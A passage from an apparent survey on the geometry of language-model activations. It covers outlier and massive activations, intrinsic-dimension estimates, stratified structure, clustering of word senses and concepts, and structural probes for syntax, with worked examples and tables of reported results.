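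Subtracting the mean is not enough if the large coordinate also varies. Suppose it is 40 for a and c but 20 for −a and −c. Centring leaves 10 and −10, and the cosine of a and c is still 100/109, or 0.92. Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. This lowers the cosine to 0.40.

Both situations occur in real models. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all early transformers with 768 dimensions. Three coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine in GPT-2's last layer, and one supplied 99.6% in layer 11 of XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged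 −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates "rogue" dimensions, but "outlier dimensions" is the more common name.

The outlier coordinates also largely determined which pairs looked similar. In layer 11 of BERT, cosines computed without one of these coordinates explained only about 5% of the variation in cosines computed with all 768. The outlier coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so raw cosines may mostly reflect punctuation and position.

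Earlier researchers had noticed that cosines in the last layers agreed poorly with human ratings of word similarity, and some concluded that these layers lose general word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel found that after they standardised the activations, cosines in the last layers agreed with the ratings about as well as those in the middle layers. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers vary a lot.

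The coordinates that dominate the geometry can have little effect on the model's predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted probabilities. In BERT, the gap between their influence on the geometry and their influence on the predictions was smaller.

### Massive activations

Other very large values are essential to the model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "activation" for a single number, so a massive activation is one very large coordinate in one token's vector. LLaMA2-7B had at most four of these among about 40,000 values at a layer. The largest was about 2,600, while the median size of all the values was 0.2. The massive activations were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed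 nearly constant until layer 30.

Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero at layer 2. The model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, and its prediction error on ordinary text became too large to compute. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no such effect. Replacing the massive values with their averages over many texts left performance unchanged. The model therefore depends on these values, although they contain almost no information about the particular text. In the bracket models in the first section, by contrast, a probe could read nesting depth but the models did not depend on it.

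In the layers after the massive values appear, tokens direct most of their attention to the few positions that have them, which adds a nearly constant term to the attention output. The massive values seem to develop because they provide this term. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit constant terms in attention, the massive values did not develop.

*House of Cards* (2024) traces massive activations to an early MLP and shows that their position depends on how the text begins. In Mistral-7B, they appear at the first full stop, unless the text starts with a special start marker, in which case they appear at the marker. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the input to one MLP controls whether they appear. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the MLP's output approaches a mixture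 of a few fixed vectors from its weights, and these vectors already have the massive coordinates. In Gemma 3, massive activations exceeded the range of a common 16-bit number format, about 65,500, and became infinite, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025).

Massive activations cannot explain why two random words have a high cosine, because most pairs of words contain no token with a massive activation. Sun and colleagues also identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that are large at many tokens, but none of these were the dimensions where massive activations occur.

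Massive activations can still ruin a measurement. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's activation vector has a length close to 3,000. An ordinary token's vector has a length of about 19 if each of its 4,096 coordinates has a magnitude of about 0.3. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, a single first token would then account for about 96% of the variance, and the first principal component would mostly separate that token from the rest.

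### How intrinsic dimension changes with depth

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud, and its estimates are far below the full dimension at every layer. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) used the TwoNN method to estimate it across the layers of transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models, from the smallest to the largest, it peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers, then fell to between 5 and 7. In three image models, it peaked at 25, 28 and 32, then fell to about 22.

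Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B, each with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They used GRIDE, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. Each sample contained the last token's activation from 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens. The estimates were on the order of ten. In four models a peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to 23. The estimates stayed low in all layers when the tokens of the source texts were shuffled, and untrained models had no peak either.

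Cheng and colleagues think the peak in dimension marks the point where a model moves from processing the surface of a text to processing its grammar and meaning. Probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words became less accurate as the peak began. Probes that detected swapped words, implausible words or clauses in the wrong order were at or near their most accurate within the peak. Different models' activations also resembled one another most consistently there. Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and prediction error. However, the 15 data points came from only five models, and none of these experiments tested the effect of changing the dimension.

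Valeriani and colleagues had instead placed meaning in the low region after the peak, where about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours belonged to its superfamily, a group with shared ancestry, even with close relatives left out. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to method, since the earlier study averaged over tokens and looked at nearest neighbours instead of training probes. The two results may well be compatible, because a probe can read a property from a direction that hardly affects distances, whereas neighbours share a property only when it affects distances strongly. Meaning could become decodable at the peak and dominate the distances later.

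Several studies in 2026 support the link with abstract processing. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the peak in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It then compared sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions that replace "and" with "that", which nests the second clause in the first. The nested versions had a higher estimated dimension, usually from around the peak onwards. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") had higher estimates than ones with the clause at the end until the peak, after which the difference vanished or, in four models, reversed. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), activations for image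 captions predicted human brain responses best after the high-dimensional phase.

These estimates also depend on the sample. Baroni and colleagues found that they mostly increased with the length of the input, so one study may report a value of 20 and another 30 only because the second used longer texts.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the curves do not measure dimension. Nearly every part of a network is a Lipschitz function, meaning it can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most some fixed factor. Such a function can bend a curve or squash a surface into a line, but it cannot turn a curve into a surface. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, as in the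 earlier studies. The rises and falls would still be informative if the estimates were too low by a consistent amount, but the proof rules this out too.

The argument has a gap when applied to language models, because the proof limits the dimension of all the tokens' activations taken together, whereas these studies record only the last token's. Attention can bring in information from other tokens, so the dimension for the last token alone could rise without contradicting the theorem. Strictly, however, that dimension is 0, because there are only finitely many 20-token texts and a finite set of points has dimension 0. It is safest to read the profile as a description of how neighbouring activations are spaced at each layer. Ordinary and shuffled text differ on any interpretation, but an estimate of 30 does not establish that a layer has 30 independent degrees of freedom.

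### One smooth surface or many pieces?

Much of this work assumes that activations lie near a manifold, a single smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this for the initial token vectors of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. On a smooth *d*-dimensional surface, the number of tokens within a small distance *r* of a given token grows like *r*ᵈ, which is a straight line with slope *d* on logarithmic axes. They looked for tokens around which the slope changes by more than chance would allow.

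| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, and passing does not prove that a token's surroundings are smooth. Many of the failures involve word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth but very sharply curved surface could also fail. The estimated dimension also varied widely from token to token. In GPT-2, the middle half of the small-scale estimates ran from 20 to 531.

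These are layer-0 vectors, which contain no context. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) accepts the result for them but proposes that activations from layer 1 onwards lie on a smooth manifold. In six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the estimated dimension was 1 to 3% of the full dimension, and curvature measurements were consistent with a smooth surface. Low dimension is weak evidence of smoothness, since two crossing lines are one-dimensional but not smooth where they meet. Robinson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the token vectors persist into the output of almost all possible transformers, though trained ones might be exceptions.

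The linear representation hypothesis predicts creases. Mackey and colleagues point out that if each activation is a sum of a few features with positive strengths, the cloud is a union of flat wedges. With three features at right angles and at most two active at once, there are three wedges, which meet like the walls and floor in the corner of a room. With four features, three wedges meet along each edge, which is impossible in a smooth surface. Mathematicians call a shape made of such pieces a stratified space. Features whose strengths are strongly correlated could add curved pieces, such as rings.

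Direct evidence from later layers is limited. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) found that the local dimension varied from point to point after the first block of a transformer, but that transformer had learned to play a memory game. In language models, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that some subspaces of the residual stream are tightly folded while others are nearly flat. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) therefore assumes only that small neighbourhoods lie close to a smooth surface. This weaker assumption is enough for most findings about particular concepts, because activations for the weekdays, for example, can form a ring in one part of the cloud even if the whole cloud isn't smooth.

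### Which comparisons need correcting

A shared mean and a few highly variable coordinates affect different measurements in different ways.

| Measurement | Effect of a large shared mean | Effect of a few highly variable coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Pushes all values towards 1 | They decide which pairs look similar |
| Distance, TwoNN and GRIDE | None, because it cancels | They decide which points are neighbours |
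| PCA | None, because PCA subtracts the mean | They take over the first components |
| Difference between two centroids | None, because it cancels | They can swamp a small real difference |

Activations therefore need to be centred before cosines are computed, and all four measurements may require rescaling or removing outliers. It is also sensible to leave out the first token for any of them, and in some models the first full stop or line break too. But standardising gives a coordinate that contains only noise as much weight as any other. It also changes angles, so anyone making a claim about angles has to specify whether it concerns raw or standardised activations.

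The choice of mean matters too. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) subtracts a separate mean for each prompt and layer, computed over the generated tokens. This works for studying how activations move within one answer, but not for comparing topics, because it removes anything that stays constant throughout an answer, which may include the topic.

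Researchers also cannot pool raw results from different layers. In GPT-2, a cosine of 0.8 between two words is well above the average for random pairs of words at layer 5 and well below it at layer 12. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive values are absent at layer 1 and present at layer 2, so a PCA of both layers would mostly show that change. Each layer needs its own mean, scale and baseline from random pairs of words. CKA can compare different layers, but researchers have to deal with the outliers first, because the directions with the most variance dominate the score.

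## Do activations group by meaning?

Ambiguous words are a good first test of whether activations group by meaning. The word "bark" starts from the same vector in the model's embedding table in both "the dog's bark" and "the bark of an oak", so only the context can move its activations apart. If the occurrences of one word form a cluster for each sense, the clusters must reflect more than which word it is.

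### The senses of one word

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, plotted BERT's activations for individual words, using 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word. The activations for "die" formed separate clusters for three meanings, and within one cluster the sentences were roughly ordered by how many people died. The researchers made these plots with UMAP, which can show misleading gaps between clusters, so they also tested the separation in the full 768 dimensions.

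The test of BERT's activations used SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word. Averaging the activations of a sense's labelled occurrences gave a centroid for that sense. Each new occurrence was then assigned the sense with the nearest centroid, or the most common sense if the word was absent from the training texts. This rule had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) of 71.1, which beat the best published result at the time. Always choosing the most common sense scored 64.8, so BERT's activations added about six points. The same rule scored 70.1 with activations from ELMo.

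Coenen and colleagues also trained a linear map that compressed the activations to 128 dimensions, and the score stayed at 71.2. They suggested that BERT represents word senses in a smaller subspace. The evidence for a special subspace is weak, however, because a random map to 128 dimensions scored 69.6. Random projections roughly preserve distances as long as they keep enough dimensions. With 16 dimensions, even the trained map scored only 65.3, hardly better than always choosing a word's most common sense.

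*Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) compared several models and found clearly separate clusters only in BERT, and only for some senses. It labelled each occurrence of a word by the nearest labelled examples instead of by centroids. One error confused "watch" meaning "look attentively" with "watch" meaning "follow with the eyes or the mind", which many readers would also confuse. Both studies show that a simple rule can decode senses from activations, but neither changed an activation to test whether BERT's predictions depend on the clusters.

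### Categories and hierarchies

Concepts also form hierarchies. For example, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived a geometry for such hierarchies. Their theory is about output vectors, the learned vectors a model uses to score the tokens in its vocabulary.

Adding a vector *v* to the last activation raises each token's score by the dot product of *v* with that token's output vector. Park and colleagues require that an "animal" vector make animal words more probable without changing the odds between "dog" and "eagle". The vector must therefore have the same dot product with the output vector of every animal word. They prove that, with a suitable choice of zero point, its dot product with the output vector of every other word is 0.

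A two-dimensional example satisfies these conditions. Let the output vectors be (1, 1) for "dog", (1, −1) for "eagle" and (0, 0) for "flower". The animal vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with "dog", 1 with "eagle" and 0 with "flower". For the mammal vector (1, 1), the dot products are 2, 0 and 0. The animal vector is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal", which is (0, 1), but 45 degrees from the mammal vector itself. The bird vector is (1, −1), so the difference between "mammal" and "bird" is (0, 2), which is also at right angles to the animal vector.

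The theory represents a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} as a triangle whose corners are the vectors for mammal, bird and fish. A category with four members forms a tetrahedron, and the general name for these shapes is a simplex. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of broader and narrower categories. They reported that the geometry of the vectors matched this hierarchy.

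Before measuring angles, they "whitened" the output vectors by subtracting the mean and rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. Whitening, like other uneven stretches of the coordinates, can change angles without changing the model's predictions.

### Would nonsense give the same shapes?

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and its longer successor, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that whitening and high dimensions are enough to produce these results. They found similar right angles and simplices after replacing the animal categories with lists of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". They also found them after replacing the trained output vectors with random ones.

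The simplices are easy to explain, because any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions will almost certainly form a simplex. A reader who repeated the experiment with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, although their corners were closer to the centre than the corners for animals.

The right angles can come from the way categories share words. Whitening pushes the output vectors towards right angles with one another, so a simple example has three tokens at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A meaningless parent category contains all three, and a child category contains only the first. If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, the parent is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the child is (1, 0, 0). The step from parent to child is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which is at right angles to the parent because their dot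 product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0.

In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described new ones. Some shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, which makes every category a random set of words. Others estimated the parent and child categories from separate sets of words.

| Output vectors | Words behind the parent and child vectors | Right angle between the parent and the step to the child? |
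|---|---|---|
| Real | Parent's words include the child's | Yes |
| Real | Parent chosen at random | No |
| Shuffled | Parent's words include the child's | Yes |
| Shuffled | No shared words | No |
| Real | No shared words | Yes |

The random parents show that high dimensionality alone does not produce the right angle. Unrelated parent and child vectors would be nearly at right angles to each other, so the step between them would not be at right angles to the parent. If the two vectors had equal lengths, the cosine between the parent and the step would be about −0.71. The third row confirms the critics' point that shared words can produce the right angle without any meaning. In the last two rows, which have no shared words, the right angle disappears for random categories but remains for real ones, so shared words do not explain it for real categories. There is no comparable defence of the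 simplices. Park replies that the contribution there was to define concept vectors with lengths, and acknowledges that real tokens are somewhat scattered around the corners.

The two sides also disagreed about whether opposite emotions should have opposite vectors. The critics found that words for joy were centred near zero along the sadness direction, but thought they should be on the negative side. Park measured a cosine of 0.22 between the joy and sadness vectors. According to the critics, the researchers argued that the vectors need not be opposite because some contexts make both emotions more probable. The critics still doubted that such vectors would be good for steering a model from one emotion to the other.

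### A hierarchy from word counts

Even if a right angle is real, it might have a simple cause. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. Nava and Wyart first consider word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from these co-occurrences. Its vectors can be approximated using the eigenvectors of a table that records how much more often each pair of words occurs together than expected by chance.

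Suppose that "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each score 1 with themselves, 0.5 with their closest relative and 0.2 with the other two. The eigenvectors of this table are:

| Pattern over flower, tree, bird, fish | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | Nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.1 | Plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | Flowers from trees |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | Birds from fish |

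The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones, so it accounts for more of the variance. Nava and Wyart proved that the main divisions run from broad to fine in any regular binary tree if the scores are positive and fall with distance in the tree. Word2vec vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B both showed the predicted pattern. A model could therefore acquire hierarchical geometry from word statistics without a special mechanism for hierarchies, although it might still use that geometry.

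These results describe output vectors, and Park and colleagues' method works only for concepts that are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies activations instead, learning a linear map from a concept's activation at one layer to that of its broader category at a later layer. This method can also handle concepts that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" and its category "baseball player". Co-occurrence also seems to affect how directions are arranged inside the model. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoder directions that are active on the same texts lie closer together than they would in a random geometry. The directions for mathematics and code, for example, form a "lobe".

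### Regions with their own directions

A sparse autoencoder uses one dictionary of directions for the whole activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the space into regions instead and gave each region a few directions of its own. They used a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It describes an activation *x* in region *k* as

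*x* = μₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + ε

Here μₖ is the centroid of the region, and the columns of *W*ₖ are its directions, ten per region in this study. The numbers in *z* give the activation's position along each direction, and ε is noise that is independent in each coordinate. Each region is therefore a cloud that can be long in some directions and thin in others. Training starts from k-means centroids, then adjusts the centroids, directions, noise and region weights to maximize the probability of the observed activations.

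An MFA uses a region's shape as well as its centre to assign points, whereas k-means uses only the centre. Suppose region A is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and region B is centred at (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The point (3, 0) is closer to B's centre, but the probability density there is proportional to exp(−½)/3 = 0.20 for A and exp(−2) = 0.14 for B. If the two regions are equally common, the point belongs to A with a probability of 60%.

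Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on 100 million activations. One region in Llama covers fiction genres, and its directions separate fantasy, television series and spy thrillers. Another contains the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues, committees and historic registers. A wider theme such as emotions can span several neighbouring regions. In a sample of 670 regions, a language model classified 61% as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three.

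An MFA represents an activation with two main pieces, the centroid and the offset from it, while a sparse autoencoder adds up many directions. Shafran and colleagues measured what share of the pieces' total length came from pieces that made sense in context. The average was 96% for the MFAs and 29% for the autoencoders, but the gap is hard to interpret because the criteria differed. An autoencoder direction counted if an existing description of it matched the text, while an MFA offset counted if the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the farthest points lacked.

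The interventions are stronger evidence. In a localisation test, the researcher tries to find the part of an activation that controls one property, such as the continent of a named entity or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, and to change the model's answer by intervening on it. The table gives accuracy in percent. Distributed alignment search has an advantage over the other three methods because it learns a subspace from labelled examples of the property.

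| Model and property | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
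| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

When Shafran and colleagues restricted the method to centroids in Gemma, accuracy hardly changed for continent, language and country, but fell from 80% to 39% for answer position. So an activation's region seems to carry geographical information that the model uses, while answer position depends on variation within regions. The method was partly supervised, because labelled examples determined which centroids and directions to change. Shafran and colleagues also trained these MFAs on the benchmark's training examples, which may have helped.

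To steer the model, they moved the last activation of "I think that" part of the way towards a centroid and let the model continue the text. A language model rated each continuation for fluency and for how well it matched the region's theme. Moving towards a centroid roughly doubled the median score in Gemma compared with adding an autoencoder direction, and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently help. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

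### Do a model's word choices reflect its activations?

If activations group by meaning, the model should treat words that are close in activation space as related. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,000 common English nouns and eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using more than 17.5 million trials of two tasks from psychology.

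In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun and 16 others and had to pick the two most related to it. For each noun, the researchers divided the other 4,999 into 313 such lists, so every other noun appeared once as an option. In the free-association task, the model produced five associated words for each noun, 126 times over. Two nouns counted as similar if the model made similar choices or gave similar associations for them. The researchers then correlated these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' activations, after subtracting the mean activation at each layer.

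| Similarities compared with a model's activations | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of fixed word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT's activations | 0.11 |

The forced choices contain much more information about the activations than the free associations. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the fixed lists, which give every pair of nouns many responses in common, whereas free associations are spread over an open vocabulary. The nearest neighbours agreed less well than the overall correlation might suggest. On average, only one in five of a noun's five nearest neighbours in activation space was also among its five nearest by forced choice, although the proportion expected by chance is about one in a thousand.

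The other models' activations were by far the best predictor, so the models share most of this geometry. For nouns left out of the fitting, the other models' activations, together with FastText and BERT, explained 56.9% of the variance in similarities. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%, and nearly all of the gain came from forced choice.

The layer whose activations best matched behaviour depended on how the researchers obtained them. It was about 30% of the way through the model when they asked for a word's meaning or used one of the task prompts, but 72% when they averaged the word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences. There is therefore no single layer at which words are arranged by meaning. The study is also correlational and did not test whether moving a noun's activation would change which words the model picks.

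### How context moves a concept

Averaging a word's activations over 50 sentences gives a single point and discards the differences between contexts. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) treated a concept as the cloud of a word's activations in different contexts and measured how particular contexts move that cloud.

One experiment used about 1,000 words, each placed in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five other prompts about things like the word's sensory properties or a typical situation involving it. A word's displacement is its activation in one of the five prompts minus its activation in the neutral one. If a prompt affected every word in the same way, all words would have the same displacement for that prompt.

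The direction along which the displacements varied most accounted for only 7 to 15% of their variance, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single vector captures what a context does. The displacements still had a good deal in common, since their reported spread corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. A single steering vector would therefore capture a substantial part of the effect but miss what is specific to each word.

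The rest of the variation is partly related to meaning. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less (correlations between −0.22 and −0.32), and concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, but they held at three depths in four models from different families.

Hu and colleagues then used one model to predict displacements in another. Suppose a prompt moves "wolf" in nearly the same direction as "dog" and "fox" in Qwen2.5-7B. The method then predicts how "wolf" moves in Llama by taking a weighted average of other words' displacements in Llama, with "dog" and "fox" weighted heavily. The predictions resembled the true displacements in length and word-specific direction, while predictions with shuffled weights were near chance. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also had displacement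 patterns more like those of Qwen2.5-32B (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with model size was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Better models may also have had better training data, so ability need not be the cause.

### What else can form a cluster?

Activations can also group by topic, because occurrences of the same sense tend to have similar neighbouring words. Coenen and colleagues joined 25,096 pairs of sentences with "and", where both sentences in a pair used the same word but in different senses. The word was closer to the wrong sense's centroid in 8.2% of cases, up from 2.4% in the separate sentences. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. Joining the sentences did not change the word's meaning, so the position of its activation depends partly on nearby uses of the other sense. But the topic of the whole text cannot explain why more than nine in ten occurrences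 stayed closer to the right centroid.

The format of a prompt can affect how activations group more than its content does. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) examined vectors made by adding up the outputs of the attention units that matter most for a task. For open-ended questions, the vectors grouped by concept, such as antonyms or categories, in both languages tested. For multiple-choice questions, they grouped together whatever the concept. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing words within the same prompt. When they scrambled the words of the prompts, the models' geometries became much less similar. The models' geometries were also much more similar to one another than to those of word2vec or GloVe, so word co-occurrence alone does not explain the similarity.

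Whether a model appears to group activations by word or by meaning depends partly on how finely one divides the space. As Shafran and colleagues increased the number of regions, more of them covered only a single word or a specific pattern. Most regions in Gemma ended up this narrow, while most in Llama still covered broad themes even with 32,000 regions. In both models, the directions inside regions also reflected meaning more often as the divisions became finer, so a region that contains only one word can still have that word's different uses arranged within it.

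## Is there a subspace for grammar?

"Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words, so a model that grouped activations only by word meaning could not represent which animal chases the other. It also needs to represent the grammatical relations between the words. Linguists often draw these relations as a dependency tree, in which every word except one depends on another word, called its head. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, "dogs" as its subject and "cats" as its object. Since 2019, researchers have looked for a subspace of activation space in which the words of a sentence are arranged like its dependency tree.

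### From trees to distances

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, and it can differ greatly from their distance in the text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that introduces the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are neighbours in the text but four links apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are one link apart in the tree.

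The distances determine every link in the tree, though not its direction, because the linked pairs are those at distance 1. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that even the ranking of pairs from nearest to farthest is enough to recover the links. An algorithm can build the tree, called the minimum spanning tree, by joining the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop.

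Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether such distances can be read from activations. Their structural probe is a matrix *B* that maps each activation *h* to a new vector *Bh*, which may be much shorter. The predicted tree distance between words *i* and *j* is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts *B* to minimise the average absolute difference between the predicted and true distances, over all pairs of words in thousands of sentences that people have annotated with trees. The language model doesn't change, and the same *B* is used for every sentence. The rows of *B* span the proposed subspace for grammar.

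Suppose *B* maps "chase" to (0, 0), "dogs" to (1, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1). The squared distance from "chase" to each noun is 1, and the squared distance between the nouns is 1² + 1² = 2, as in the tree. A second probe predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the top of the tree, from the squared length of its vector. The squared lengths in this example also match the depths, which are 0 for "chase" and 1 for each noun.

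### Why the distance is squared

Coenen and colleagues prove that plain distance can fit only chains, which have no branches. With plain distance, "dogs" and "cats" would have to be 2 apart and each 1 away from "chase", so "chase" would have to be the midpoint of a straight line between them. In "dogs often chase cats", a third word, "often", attaches to the verb. It would have to be directly opposite "dogs", at the same point as "cats", but "often" and "cats" should be 2 apart.

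Squared distances between points can exactly match the number of links between words in any parse tree. In one such arrangement, the top word sits at the origin and every other word sits one unit from its head, with each link at right angles to all the others. Two words separated by *m* links are then *m* perpendicular unit steps apart, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is *m*. An exact fit for a sentence of *n* words needs *n* − 1 dimensions, one for each link.

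Coenen and colleagues note that placing each word one unit from its head in a random direction gives approximately the right distances. This works because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 64 dimensions, two words four links apart would have a squared distance of 4, give or take about 0.6. A model could therefore produce the geometry of a whole tree without comparing distant words, as long as each word's vector includes a copy of its head's vector plus a component of its own.

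BERT's trees are approximate. Every link should have a squared length of 1, but Coenen and colleagues found averages from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. They suggest that BERT's representation of syntax includes quantitative differences that dependency trees leave out.

### The first results

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts annotated with their grammar. The table shows the percentage of links the spanning tree recovered and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

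| What the probe was given | Links recovered | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| No activations: each word joined to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors after a random, untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

Joining neighbouring words recovers almost half of the links, and a random layer that mixes in context recovers 60%. The fair measure of what the models learned is therefore their lead of about 20 points over the random layer. The depth probe on BERT-large also found the top word of the tree in 90% of sentences.

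The matrix *B* could use all 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large, but limiting it to 64 or 128 lost no accuracy. This is the main evidence that a fairly small subspace is enough to recover the trees.

### One subspace for several languages

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) applied the probe to a single model trained on text in 104 languages. They tested 11 of these languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian, and varied which languages they trained the probe on.

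| Languages used to train the probe | Average links recovered |
|---|---|
| The language being tested | 76.8% |
| All eleven | 74.1% |
| The ten others | 70.4% |
| The single best other language | 68.5% |
| The language being tested, but with random layers in the model | 52.9% |

A probe trained without any trees from the tested language kept most of the advantage over the random layers, so the subspaces for different languages must overlap, though only partially. For Chinese, a probe trained on the ten other languages recovered 51%, compared with 66% for a probe trained on Chinese and 44% for joining neighbouring words. Probes also transferred better between languages whose subspaces were at smaller angles (rank correlation 0.78).

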